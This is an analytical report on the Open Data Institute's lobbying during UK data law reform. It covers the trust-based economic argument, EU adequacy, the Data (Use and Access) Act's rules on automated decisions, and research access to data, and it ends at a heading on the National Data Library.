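# The Open Data Institute and UK data law reform: automated decisions, data access and smart data

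## The ODI, the bills and its argument from trust

The Open Data Institute (ODI) is a British non-profit company that works on how governments and firms collect, share and use data. Sir Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and the computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt founded it in 2012. It sells training and consultancy, does research, publishes guides and lobbies on policy. Since 2019 it has tried to shape each round of reform to the UK's data laws. The most important of these laws is the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that Britain kept from the EU after Brexit and amended in 2025. It sets the terms on which organisations may use information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights over that information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK GDPR.

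After Brexit, ministers wanted a lighter version of that law, mainly to save businesses money and make research easier. The ODI has argued ever since, with little change, that people and organisations share data when they trust the system that handles it. In its view, a reform that cuts compliance costs by weakening protection may therefore cost the country more than it saves.

### Who pays for the ODI

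In May 2012 the UK government (2012) committed up to £10 million over five years to help start the ODI, hoping that new businesses would grow out of the data the government was then releasing. Since 2017 the ODI has met running costs of around £6 million a year from grants and commercial revenue, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's profile, *Open Data Institute*. The ODI has no shareholders and says it puts any commercial surplus back into the organisation. *Data Protection and Digital Information (no. 2) bill* (2023), the ODI's response to one of the reform bills, lists companies, philanthropies, governments and intergovernmental bodies among the ODI's funders.

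The ODI advises the government, receives funding from it and lobbies it, sometimes in the same week. On 18 May 2021 the government published its response to a consultation on its National Data Strategy, which described how the ODI's work would help carry out the strategy. The same day, the ODI (2021) announced a programme for 2021–22 with funding from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). It covered data literacy, new kinds of data-sharing organisation, and "data assurance", the audits, standards and certificates that organisations use to show that their data and practices are sound. One purpose of the assurance work was to "help influence new data legislation", which DCMS was drawing up.

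The ODI announced all this openly, and the money did not stop it from attacking DCMS's economic case for reform six months later. It does have a commercial interest in some of the remedies it proposes, though that doesn't make its advice wrong. Its submissions regularly urge the government to promote data literacy and data assurance, and the ODI sells training and develops assurance products.

### From strategy to statute

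The government opened the process in 2019 with a call for evidence on a National Data Strategy. The ODI replied that July with *The ODI's submission to the UK National Data Strategy* (2019), which pointed officials to existing research. DCMS's *UK National Data Strategy* (2020) came out on 9 September 2020, and the ODI (2020) responded formally before the consultation closed on 9 December. The strategy set out aims for data skills, availability and responsible use, but changed no law. One of its five "missions" was a data regime that would be both "pro-growth" and trusted. When ministers reported on the roughly 250 responses in May 2021, the ODI noted that respondents had warned against weaker data protection, and that nobody yet knew what the new regime would contain.

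The government published its proposals for data law reform on 9 September 2021 in a consultation paper called "Data: a new direction". It proposed simpler rules for researchers and AI developers, lighter data protection duties for businesses and an overhaul of the ICO. The ODI held three expert roundtables, one of them on research, and submitted its response on the closing day, 19 November.

The government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) in 2022 and replaced it with a "No. 2" version in March 2023. The No. 2 Bill would have relaxed the rules on human involvement in automated decisions and made it easier for firms to refuse people's requests for their own data. It would also have removed or reduced the duties to appoint a data protection officer, keep records, and carry out impact assessments, which are written studies of the risks of a planned use of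 personal data. It would have let ministers set priorities for the ICO. The Bill also included powers the ODI wanted for setting up smart data schemes, under which firms must pass a customer's data to an authorised third party when the customer asks. The Bill fell at the 2024 election.

The new government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill (DUA Bill) in October 2024. The two Houses of Parliament sent it back and forth for weeks, mostly over AI and copyright, before it became the DUA Act on 19 June 2025. The Act amends the UK GDPR and the separate rules on privacy in electronic communications, gives smart data schemes and digital identity services a legal basis, loosens the test for sending personal data abroad, and reconstitutes the ICO as the Information Commission. Much of the Act depends on secondary legislation. In its June 2025 commentary, the ODI called the Act "a significant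 and positive step forward" but expressed a worry about Europe.

### What the ODI wanted from the National Data Strategy

The ODI put its draft position out for public comment in December 2020, in *Outline of the ODI's draft response to the National Data Strategy consultation*. Its central request was that the government treat data as national infrastructure, like roads or power lines. The ODI means more by this than datasets. Its definition of data infrastructure has five parts:

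- data assets, such as datasets, identifiers and registers
- the standards and technologies used to look after them and give access to them
- the guidance and policies on their use
- the organisations that govern them
- the communities that contribute to them or feel the effects of decisions made with them

The definition matters for the later arguments because it includes rules and regulators in the infrastructure. Under this definition, cutting safeguards means cutting part of the infrastructure.

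On data protection, the outline recommended that the government "build on GDPR rather than undermine it". If Britain had to diverge from EU law, the outline proposed using the GDPR as a foundation and adding rights for groups and businesses, fuller rights to move data between services, consent that people can adjust over time, and some way of addressing the tracking and profiling behind online advertising.

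Group rights were the boldest item on that list. The ODI explained its reasoning more fully in written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in February 2022. Genetic data about one person is also data about that person's relatives, so a law that gives rights only to individuals misses some of the people affected. The ODI argued that the GDPR began as a consumer right and makes no provision for collective harms, or for collective benefits such as public health. This criticism is persuasive, but the outline left open who would hold a group right and who could go to court over it. The ODI did not include group rights when it summarised its final response for the inquiry.

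The final response kept the proposal for an independent watchdog to monitor public bodies' use of data and AI and hold them to account. The government had a Data Ethics Framework for its own staff, but the ODI could not tell how many teams used it or who checked their work. In its 2022 evidence, the ODI argued that this job was not being done by the ICO, the National Audit Office or the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. It said the Centre could take on the job if it answered to Parliament instead of ministers. In 2023, the ODI raised the same concern about the No. 2 Bill, objecting that it would leave the ICO answerable to a government whose own data use the ICO regulates. The Information Commissioner at the time supported the changes.

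To show that government had a trust problem, the ODI cited a survey it had run with YouGov, *Nearly 9 in 10 people think it's important that organisations use personal data ethically* (2019). In it, 87% of British adults said that ethical use of data about them was important or very important, but only 30% trusted central government to handle that data ethically, and 31% trusted local government. These two figures look less bad beside the other results, since just 34% trusted their own family and friends with personal data, and the NHS, at 59%, was the only kind of organisation that more than half trusted. Still, 44% wanted government and regulators to have the main responsibility for ethical handling, well above the 30% who trusted central government to handle data ethically itself. A watchdog independent of ministers is a reasonable way to address that gap.

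### The argument from trust, link by link

The ODI argues against deregulation on the grounds that safeguards produce trust, trust leads people and organisations to share data, and shared data produces economic value. A government that cuts safeguards to save businesses money may therefore lose more from reduced data sharing than it gains from the savings. In its 2022 evidence, the ODI said that a measure that frees up data now but damages trust will shrink the benefits later.

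The ODI objected to "Data: a new direction" on the same ground. Its 2021 response criticised the economic analysis DCMS had published alongside the proposals for a "narrow focus on direct compliance costs to business", which left out the long-term benefits and harms of data. The ODI also asked for sustainable, fairly shared growth, wider participation in data innovation, investment in data skills, and help for regulators in building their own technology. Experts at its roundtables doubted whether new legislation was the right tool, and said that transparency does little for trust without accountability and a means of redress.

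The ODI was right to object, because an analysis that leaves out either the costs or the benefits is a poor guide. Estimating what was left out is harder. The ODI had already paid the consultancy Frontier Economics to attempt this, using money from the state agency Innovate UK, and summarised the study in *The economic impact of trust in data ecosystems* (2021). The study supports the ODI's argument, but some steps are much weaker than others.

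Frontier's model assumed that safeguards produce trust, and Frontier then looked for evidence of this in real events. The evidence from the GDPR was mixed. Such rules may at first deter sharing, because they burden the organisations that hold data, and sharing might only later recover and pass its old level. This partly supports the ministers' case, since compliance costs can hold data back. It is also a reason not to change the rules again, because British firms had already borne the cost of adjusting to the GDPR and would have to adjust again under a new regime. Frontier's interviewees said it was difficult to attribute any change in sharing to a particular rule.

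The fourth wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey raises a more direct doubt about the ODI's argument. It found that people's preferences about data sharing depend mainly on which organisations are involved, and less on how the data would be used or what safeguards were in place. If so, a reform could remove many safeguards without making most people less willing to share their data. The ODI can fairly reply that trust in an organisation is not always enough to win public support. Two NHS schemes for pooling patients' records, care.data in 2013–14 and General Practice Data for Planning and Research in 2021, both met a public backlash, although the NHS is the body people trust most.

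Frontier estimated the second link, from trust to sharing, by combining seven academic studies. A rise of one point on a five-point scale of trust went with a rise of 0.27 points on a five-point scale of data sharing, so moving from the bottom of the trust scale to the top would go with a rise of only 1.08 points in sharing. Frontier called the effect moderate and concluded that more trust, without other improvements, was unlikely to be enough. The studies measured how willing people said they were to share, which may differ from what they do, and most concerned individuals rather than organisations. A small group of studies suggested that trust matters more where there is little of it to begin with. *How trust is a key to the value of data*, the ODI's own interpretation of the findings, describes the link only as a correlation.

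Frontier's most telling evidence for the ODI concerns breaches of trust. In every case it examined, a breach left fewer people willing to share data with the organisation responsible, sometimes permanently. This suggests that the ODI could improve its usual argument by saying that safeguards are worthwhile if they prevent scandals. Customers notice scandals, but few know whether a firm has a data protection officer or would notice if the post disappeared.

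The last step in the argument, that data sharing produces economic benefits, relies on figures from earlier research. Frontier reported that sharing public and private data can generate benefits worth 1% to 2.5% of GDP, or $700 billion to $1.75 trillion across the twenty largest economies. This range comes from a 2019 OECD report, as the ODI's *Evidence base on the value of data sharing, access and use* shows. Such estimates are uncertain, and those in the same briefing for open data alone range from 0.08% to 7.19% of GDP. In *Data assurance can help grow the UK economy*, an article for Civil Service World, the ODI nevertheless presented the 1% to 2.5% range as a finding about the UK from its work with Frontier.

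The published summary seems to contain an error where it combines these estimates. It gives $47.3 billion to $118.3 billion as the worldwide gain from a 25% increase in data sharing, but a quarter of $700 billion is $175 billion. The published figures fit a 25% increase in *trust*. Multiplying 25% by Frontier's 0.27 gives a 6.75% increase in sharing, which is worth about $47 billion on a total of $700 billion. On that reading, a substantial rise in trust would be worth roughly 0.07% to 0.17% of GDP, which is a significant sum for a large economy but far less than the headline range. This estimate still assumes that value grows in proportion to sharing. It also combines evidence about individuals' trust with evidence about the value of organisations' data, a mismatch that Frontier acknowledged.

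The ODI's conclusion depends on how much trust a particular cut would destroy, but the study cannot provide that figure and the 2023 response did not give one. The evidence supports "can lose money" but not "will lose money".

### The European test

The European Commission is certain to notice a change in the safeguards, because it reads the statute. It decides whether a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely, a finding known as adequacy, which the UK received in 2021. Trust here is a formal decision by a single institution, and if the UK lost it, personal data could no longer flow freely from the EU.

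In 2023 the ODI quoted the government's own impact assessment on the cost of losing EU adequacy. Businesses would face one-off costs of £190 million to £460 million for standard contractual clauses, the template contracts they would need to bring data in from the EU. Britain would also lose £210 million to £420 million a year in export revenue. The ODI added that firms trading with Europe would have to follow EU rules whatever Parliament did, and might apply the stricter regime throughout. That point weakens the case for divergence as much as the headline costs do, since a firm that keeps to the GDPR anyway saves nothing from a looser British law. The headline costs would arise only if Britain lost adequacy, so they need to be discounted by the chance of that happening. If the chance were one in ten, the expected loss of exports would be £21 million to £42 million a year.

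The DUA Act changed the test for transferring personal data abroad. Under the old law, ministers could approve a foreign country only if its protection was "essentially equivalent" to the UK's. The Act requires protection that is "not materially lower". This matters to the EU because data that enters Britain from the EU can then be sent on to countries the EU has not approved. The ODI reported in June 2025 that a coalition including the Open Rights Group and European Digital Rights had warned the EU's justice commissioner of "a systematic weakening of privacy and data protection standards". The UK government insisted that the country's adequacy status was safe. The ODI did not predict that the UK would lose that status, but thought the EU would examine the new test closely.

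The European Commission extended its 2021 adequacy decisions for the UK by six months so that it could study the DUA Act. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave an opinion in October 2025. On 19 December 2025 the Commission announced in *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025) that it had renewed both decisions, one for general data protection and one for law enforcement. Taking the Act into account, it found UK safeguards still "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

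The renewal counts against the more alarmed forecasts and shows that Britain could loosen at least some rules without the consequences the ODI had predicted. It is weaker evidence against the ODI's own warning, which concerned the No. 2 Bill, a different text that never became law. The decision may also have depended on more than the quality of the safeguards. A commentary from the University of East Anglia's law school interprets the renewal as a judgement that continuity in data flows mattered more than short-term divergence.

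The renewed decisions run until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years. eucrim's *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK* notes that the Commission must keep monitoring UK law under the law enforcement decision. So far, the Commission has judged the UK's new transfer test mainly on its statutory wording. The Commission would find the test harder to accept if UK ministers used it to approve transfers to a country that the EU would refuse.

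## Automated decisions and the safeguards around them

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by a computer without meaningful human involvement. The right covered decisions that had a legal effect on them, such as refusal of a visa, or an effect of similar weight. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO lists automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment by software without real human involvement as examples of decisions with an effect of similar weight.

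The right had three exceptions, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, sets out in its written evidence on the DUA Bill. A decision could be fully automated if the person had given explicit consent, if it was necessary for a contract with that person, or if a law with suitable protections authorised it. An organisation that used an exception still had to give people a way to challenge the result.

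### The replacement, article by article

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Automated decisions using most data were previously banned with some exceptions, but are now allowed if they meet certain conditions.

Article 22A defines which decisions the rules cover, and the scope is much as before. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The word "meaningful" previously appeared only in guidance. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to assess or predict something about a person.

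The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so a lot depends on how the ICO interprets it. The ICO's draft guidance says that the reviewer should understand how the system works and where it goes wrong, take the relevant data into account, and have the authority to change the outcome. Every decision has to be reviewed before it takes effect, so spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement in its decisions.

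The ICO also excludes some automatic results from the rules. When a business refuses certain payment cards, its software is only applying a choice the business made in advance. By contrast, a lettings platform makes a decision about a person when it turns them away after analysing their payment behaviour and landlords' ratings.

Article 22B still bans fully automated significant decisions that use any "special category" data, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation. There are two exceptions. The first applies when the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second applies when the use of the data serves a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

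The same article bars organisations from using "recognised legitimate interests" to justify a solely automated significant decision. The Act created this list of purposes, which organisations can rely on without weighing them against people's rights. Organisations can still use ordinary legitimate interests, which do require that weighing.

Under Article 22C, an organisation that lets a computer decide must:

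- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it

Article 22C sets no deadline for these safeguards and doesn't require a personal explanation. The Public Law Project feared that organisations would only put a general statement in an obscure privacy notice.

Article 22D lets ministers change the scope of these rules through regulations, which both Houses must approve. Ministers can declare that a type of human involvement is or isn't meaningful, or that a type of decision does or doesn't have a similarly significant effect. They can also add to the safeguards, though they can't use that power to amend Article 22C. This limit is weaker than it looks, because ministers can take a type of decision outside Article 22C by declaring that it doesn't have a similarly significant effect.

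The Public Law Project gave the example of someone's Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, being suspended automatically while officials investigate a suspected fraud. Ministers might struggle to exclude this case by calling the effect insignificant, because the ICO treats refusing a benefit as a legal effect and the ministers' power covers only effects of similar weight to legal ones. They could still try to exclude it by declaring some minimal form of human involvement to be meaningful.

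Police and other law enforcement bodies have a parallel set of rules, which cover only decisions with adverse effects. These bodies can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Ministers brought section 80 into force on 5 February 2026 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*, which leave the old safeguards in place for earlier decisions. The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. In November the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming", so organisations have been applying the new law for ten months with only draft guidance.

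A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also due. In October, the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents, which are software that books, buys or shares data on someone's behalf. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the responses will inform the code.

### One job applicant under both laws

Suppose a retailer's software scores job applications and rejects a woman because of her work history and test results, without anyone at the company seeing her application.

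Under the old Article 22, the retailer needed one of the three exceptions. No law authorises this kind of sifting, so the retailer had to obtain her explicit consent or show that deciding by software was necessary for entering into a contract with her. If it could do neither, it broke the law when the software rejected her, whether or not she complained.

Under the new rules the rejection can be lawful. The retailer needs an ordinary legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in handling applications quickly, and it must provide the Article 22C safeguards. The woman can have a person look at her case, but she has to ask. If the software also used information about a health condition, the stricter rule in Article 22B would apply.

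Suppose a manager approves every rejection without reading it. The decisions would still count as solely automated under both the old law and the new one, because a click isn't meaningful involvement. Under the old law, the retailer would have been breaking the ban unless an exception applied. Now, as the Public Law Project pointed out, it may go ahead if it uses no special category data and provides the safeguards. But a retailer that believes the click is enough will probably never tell the applicant that she can ask for a review.

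Employers probably often make solely automated hiring decisions without all the safeguards the law requires. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, its report on automated hiring, and found that many were likely to be doing this. The employers had volunteered and the ICO wasn't auditing them, so the report can't show how widespread the practice is. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be automating decisions about jobseekers, and all of them agreed to act on its recommendations, according to *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

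The ICO held those conversations between March 2025 and January 2026, when the old ban was still in force and any employer making decisions by software alone needed an exception. The findings suggest that the ban affected recruitment less than its defenders supposed.

### The ODI's case against clause 11

Clause 11 of the DPDI (No. 2) Bill would have relaxed the same rule. In its May 2023 response, the ODI objected that this would put the burden of complaining on the consumer or employee whom a decision had harmed. People often can't tell that software has treated them unfairly, because they can't see inside the system and most couldn't interpret it if they did. The ODI argued that in many cases unfairness shows up only across a whole population.

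Suppose software rejects 70% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones with equally good records. A rejected older applicant sees only their own result, which looks the same as a rejected younger applicant's. Only someone with all the results can spot the difference, so it is likely to go undetected under a law that relies on individual complaints.

The ODI was right about this, but it is an odd argument for keeping the old Article 22, because a conscientious manager who reads one application at a time can't see a pattern across thousands either. The old rule had some value because it required employers to justify automation before they used it, but it didn't require anyone to compare results between groups. The argument supports the ODI's other demands much better, such as public registers of algorithms and assessments of their effects.

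The ODI also misdescribed the law it was defending. It wrote that significant automated decisions "must have an element of human oversight", omitting the three exceptions under which a computer could already decide alone. Clause 11 would still have been a large change, but it would have extended a practice the law allowed in some cases.

Besides opposing clause 11, the ODI said people should be able to object to automated processes that significantly affect their lives, especially those with no human oversight or route of appeal.

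### Registers, impact assessments and the Lords

The ODI wanted the law to require organisations to report their use of algorithms. The government had raised mandatory reporting in its consultation and most respondents had agreed, but ministers left it out of the Bill. Public bodies already had a template for this reporting, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government had developed. The ODI also wanted the Bill to go further on transparency for employers and technology platforms.

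Experience since then supports compulsion, at least for the public sector. In its evidence on the DUA Bill, the Public Law Project said that departments' compliance had been low, though it was improving under the Labour government. The charity's own register listed 55 tools that were missing from the official one. Canada requires federal bodies to publish assessments of their automated systems, but leaves enforcement to the government itself. By February 2025 these bodies had published 25 assessments, while an independent register had 303 entries. Some of those entries may not have needed an assessment, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

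The ODI argued that impact assessments make organisations look for problems at the start of a project. It cited research by the Institute for Government, a think tank, in which people who had shared data during the pandemic valued the assessments. It also gave the example of the Department for Education, which had been adding students' religion to named records. The public found out only after campaigners pressed the department to complete and publish an assessment.

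The ODI overstated the change when it told MPs that these assessments would "no longer be needed" under the Bill, which would have replaced them with a slimmer assessment of high-risk processing. In its briefing to the Lords a year later, the ODI supported amendments to make public authorities publish the assessments under the relevant clause and to widen what they covered, which makes sense only if the Bill still required assessments.

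In that 2024 briefing, the ODI backed a long list of amendments. Some would have kept the existing duty to carry out impact assessments, required public bodies to use the algorithm reporting standard, and let Parliament rather than the government appoint the Information Commissioner. Two others would have gone further than the old law.

One amendment would have extended the rules to *partly* automated decisions. In the retail example, a manager might read the application properly and still give the software's score too much weight. Neither the old law nor the new one clearly covers that. The EU's Court of Justice had partly addressed this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA. It held that a credit score could itself be a solely automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. The amendment would have spared people from arguing over whether a decision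 was solely automated, but it could also have covered a great many routine decisions that use a score at some stage.

The other amendment would have let organisations bring data protection complaints themselves. This fits the ODI's point about populations better than anything else in the briefing, because a charity or union can gather hundreds of cases and see patterns that no single applicant could. The amendments fell with the Bill.

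### Who spoke up on clause 80

Clause 80 of the DUA Bill relaxed the same rule, and the ODI said much less about it this time. The day after the Bill appeared in October 2024, the ODI noted campaigners' warnings that there must be human oversight when organisations automate data protection tasks, and said it "repeatedly advocates" for this. It also promised to watch what the Bill did about algorithmic transparency. But its *Written Evidence to the Public Bill Committee* of February 2025 concentrated on smart data, digital identity, consent and people's access to their own data, and made no recommendation on automated decisions, algorithm reporting, impact assessments or the regulator's independence.

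The ODI also did not sign the two main joint letters. The Open Rights Group (2024) published one, addressed to the Secretary of State, on 6 December, with signatories including Amnesty International UK and Privacy International. Marcus, Chaggar, Coldicutt and colleagues (2025) sent the other to the Commons committee on the Bill. The ODI has not explained the change in any of these documents.

The technology industry supported the clause. Its trade association, techUK, argued in its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) that automation makes services faster and more consistent, and quoted the ICO's view that the new rules struck "a good balance". Many of its examples don't help its case, because the old Article 22 never restricted them. These include speeding up logins, matching customers with tax advisers, and sorting and digitising paper letters,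 as the US Department of Veterans Affairs does. techUK also classed initial credit checks as low-risk, although an automatic refusal of credit is one of the ICO's standard examples of a significant decision.

Its best example is fraud. A bank may have seconds to stop a suspicious payment, and the ICO says freezing an account can be a significant decision. In such cases, it is sensible to act first and offer a human review afterwards. techUK also cited an estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions that its fraud-detection models could save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31. But according to the Public Law Project, the department names human involvement as a key safeguard in that work, so the estimate is weak evidence of the value of removing people.

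The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy briefing* (2025) made the most practical objection. The institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, argued that a ban makes a company work out before launch which exception it can use, while a permission with safeguards lets it set up a weak complaints process and discover the weakness only when people try to use it. The institute proposed several requirements that are not in Article 22C. Companies would record their safeguards in an impact assessment before taking any decisions, answer requests within a month and give people a personal explanation.

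The ODI was less careful in saying that people would "no longer get to choose" whether a computer decided about them, because only the consent exception had given them a choice. In one study it cited, putting a human in the loop made participants 7% more likely to support an automated system but generally made the decisions less accurate. Human review may therefore win public trust, which matters to the ODI's wider argument, without improving the decisions.

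The Public Law Project disputed the government's claim that the stricter rule for special category data would limit discrimination. Postcodes and other ordinary data can stand in for sensitive characteristics. In 2020 an algorithm marked down the A-level results of disadvantaged students in England without using any sensitive data. A Dutch system called SyRI, which used records such as water bills, led officials to accuse innocent migrants of welfare fraud. These cases are strong evidence that Article 22B draws the line in the wrong place. However, the Open Rights Group's letter to ministers went too far in saying that students could not challenge a decision like the A-level one under the new rules, because Article 22C gives people a right to contest solely automated decisions.

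Labour's record made clause 80 of the DUA Bill awkward to defend. In opposition, Baroness Jones had tabled an amendment to the DPDI Bill that would have required human reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to change a decision. As the minister taking the DUA Bill through the Lords, she presented clause 80 as a clarification, and the government left that requirement out.

### What the ODI got

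The DUA Act dropped the earlier Bill's plan to replace impact assessments, and the ICO still includes them in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). But public authorities have no new duty to publish their assessments.

The ODI had asked for a right to object to automated decisions and got something close to it, since people can now contest a decision and have a person review it. The general ban, which the ODI had wanted to keep, is gone, and the rules still don't cover partly automated decisions. The Act doesn't let organisations complain without a mandate from the people affected.

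The algorithm reporting standard has no statutory force either. In opposition, Baroness Jones had backed a statutory duty, but as a minister she relied on budget controls that require a team to promise to publish a record before it receives money for a new tool. These controls don't cover tools already in use. The Public Law Project found that the Department for Work and Pensions had published no record for a model it was using to flag risky applications for advance benefit payments.

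The outcome for the regulator is mixed. The government dropped the earlier plan to let ministers set the ICO's priorities, which the ODI welcomed in October 2024. The DUA Act abolished the single office of Information Commissioner and transferred its functions to an Information Commission with a board. The Commission took over with the same powers on 30 September 2026, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

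But Parliament doesn't choose who runs the Information Commission. A government department began recruiting its chair in July, according to the ICO's statement *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026), and the post was still vacant when the Commission opened. The last Information Commissioner had resigned after an independent investigation upheld several allegations about his conduct. On 26 November the Secretary of State, Nandy, appointed the barrister Karon Monaghan KC to examine the wider organisation (*Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*, 2026). Monaghan will also look at the Commission's relationship with its sponsor department, DCMS, whose use of personal data the Commission regulates.

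## Access to data for research and AI

Three obstacles can stop a researcher or AI developer from using a dataset. The law may forbid the use, the organisation that holds the data may refuse to share it, or the files may be in too poor a state for a computer to process. Changing the law may therefore not be enough to open up data, which is easy to miss because people on all sides of the debate call each obstacle a problem of "access". The ODI has put most of its effort into getting holders to share data and improving the files.

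### What the Act changed for researchers

The UK GDPR gives researchers more freedom than most other users of personal data. They can reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it for longer than usual, as long as they follow certain safeguards. Who gets this freedom depends on what counts as research. The DUA Act defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded and whether or not commercial. Public health studies must also be in the public interest.

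A drug company's analysis of its own trials would easily qualify. An AI company might argue that training a new model also qualifies, and the ICO or a court would have to decide whether that was reasonable.

The Act also lets people consent to an area of scientific research, such as heart disease, if the researchers follow recognised ethical standards. Consent normally has to be for a specific purpose, but researchers can't always describe every purpose in advance. For example, a woman might give a blood sample for heart research in 2026, and scientists might think of a new test to run on it in 2031. Where possible, researchers must also let people consent to only part of the research.

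Both changes are smaller than they look because the Act gave binding force to positions already in the GDPR's recitals, which explain how to read it. The recitals supported a broad view of research that included privately funded work, and they accepted consent to areas of research. Researchers gain certainty, but little of what they can do now was clearly unlawful before.

That fits what researchers said in 2021, when the ODI and Wellcome, a charity that funds health research, held a roundtable on the government's proposals. They said repeatedly that better guidance could help them more than new legislation, which might create fresh uncertainty. The ODI's *Data protection reform and the future of data policy*, a post from early 2023, concluded that the main obstacles don't necessarily require a change in the law, and cited the Institute for Government, which wanted ministers to work on cultural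 barriers and data literacy. The researchers were largely right about the value of guidance and the risk of uncertainty, though one roundtable can't speak for everyone who does research, and a small company without a legal team may find a definition in statute more useful than a university does.

Research on social media is different because companies can refuse to share their data. The Act lets ministers make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. In October 2024, the ODI said the aim was better evidence on the scale of online harms and on whether measures against them work. Researchers gain no access under this power until ministers use it, and they would then need data they could interpret. The ODI's *Reports* page lists two later studies, one of shared infrastructure for public-benefit access to platform data and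 another of the "semantic data" (data labelled with its meaning) that people need to scrutinise platforms.

### NHS records and genomic data

Problems can also arise when data holders are willing to share. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS trust gave Google DeepMind, an AI company, access to patient records, and the ICO later ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. The ODI used the case to argue that the government should make clear what the public gets in return when a company works with public data, since the company may learn things that it can turn into profitable products. The ODI had asked for this in its 2021 response to "Data: a new direction".

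When the government began consulting on a ten-year plan for the NHS in October 2024, Sir Nigel Shadbolt said the health service had "a complex history with large IT solutions". He asked for strong governance, modern security and open standards to prevent the owners of proprietary systems from locking up the data. He also wanted several suppliers, rather than one, to build and maintain the infrastructure. The ODI repeated this when the DUA Bill appeared a few days later, and warned against arrangements that "disproportionately benefit the owners of proprietary systems".

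Its model was OpenSAFELY, a project at Oxford led by Ben Goldacre. Researchers using OpenSAFELY write their analysis as code and send it to the secure system that holds the linked patient records, instead of asking for a copy of the records as they normally would. The code runs there, and the researchers receive only summary results, which staff check first. The project also publishes the code, so anyone can see what each team did with the data.

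This makes it much easier for a data holder to grant access, because no copy leaves its control. It suits some kinds of research better than others. Counting how many vaccinated patients later went to hospital is straightforward, but training a large AI model may need far more computing power than a health records system has. For genomic data, the government has responded by providing computing power where the data is held. Its *National Data Library* (2026) progress update describes Genomics England's research environment, a secure cloud platform that hosts the National Genomics Research Library and provides the computing for large-scale analysis, including demanding AI work.

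When there are several suppliers, each extra system has to work with all the others, a problem the ODI didn't discuss in these statements. This is manageable only with common standards. The Act helps by providing for information standards in health and adult social care, which the ODI welcomed. The government expected that making patients' data easier to transfer would save 140,000 hours of NHS staff time a year, which is less than six minutes for each of the roughly 1.5 million staff in England.

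Researchers may benefit more from the Health Data Research Service, a planned single point of secure access to regional and national health data. The UK government and Wellcome have backed it with up to £600 million. Delivery was due to begin by December 2026, with full operation in December 2030. The ODI's concern about one company running the infrastructure applies to the service as much as to anything in the Act, although a single point of access does not require a single supplier.

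The ODI did ask for new law on genomic data. In its February 2025 evidence to the Commons committee on the Bill, it called for an amendment to define "robust safeguards for genomic and other sensitive data categories". It argued that this would support research that depends on securely managed data and match international frameworks. But it did not say what the safeguards should be, and genetic data was already in the special categories that the UK GDPR protects most strongly, so MPs had little basis for judging what the amendment would add. The ODI's earlier point about relatives, from the case for group rights, would have been a better argument. Broad consent makes that point more pressing, because the woman in the heart study can agree to decades of unspecified research and her brother has no say.

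### What "AI-ready" means

Suppose a council publishes a spreadsheet called "Data Q3" that anyone may download. Its "Date" column contains entries such as 03/04/25, and its "Type" column contains the numbers 1 to 9. A person can ring the council and find out that the sheet lists burglaries and that 4 means a break-in at a shop. An AI system has to infer the meanings from the file, and may well read 3 April as 4 March.

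The ODI calls data "AI-ready" when a machine can find it, read it and judge its limits without that phone call. The first version of its framework, from spring 2025, covered three aspects, and an updated version added governance:

- the dataset itself, which should follow standards, use terms consistently, have identifying details removed and let users spot imbalances, such as groups that are missing from the data
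- the metadata, or data about the data, which should be machine-readable and give the source and the legal terms of use
- the surrounding infrastructure, including portals, version control and APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another
- the governance of the data

The ODI based the requirements on a literature review, interviews with experts and its own staff's experience. Most of the requirements are good data management practices that statisticians would have recognised long before chatbots existed. This is a strength, because the work will still be useful if the technology changes.

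In February 2025 the ODI asked Parliament to make the Bill "mandate the development and use of AI-ready, contextual data standards". Its example was the enterprise knowledge graph, a database that records how things relate to each other, such as which meter belongs to which account. The request came too early, because the ODI had not yet published its own framework. The ODI also made the request in its evidence on smart data, which concerns customers' data held by firms, so it might not have helped with government datasets like the council's spreadsheet.

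The Act contains no such mandate. The ODI has had more success with guidance. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI*, which public bodies do not have to follow, cite the ODI's framework when they define an AI-ready dataset.

### The National Data Library and NDL-Lite

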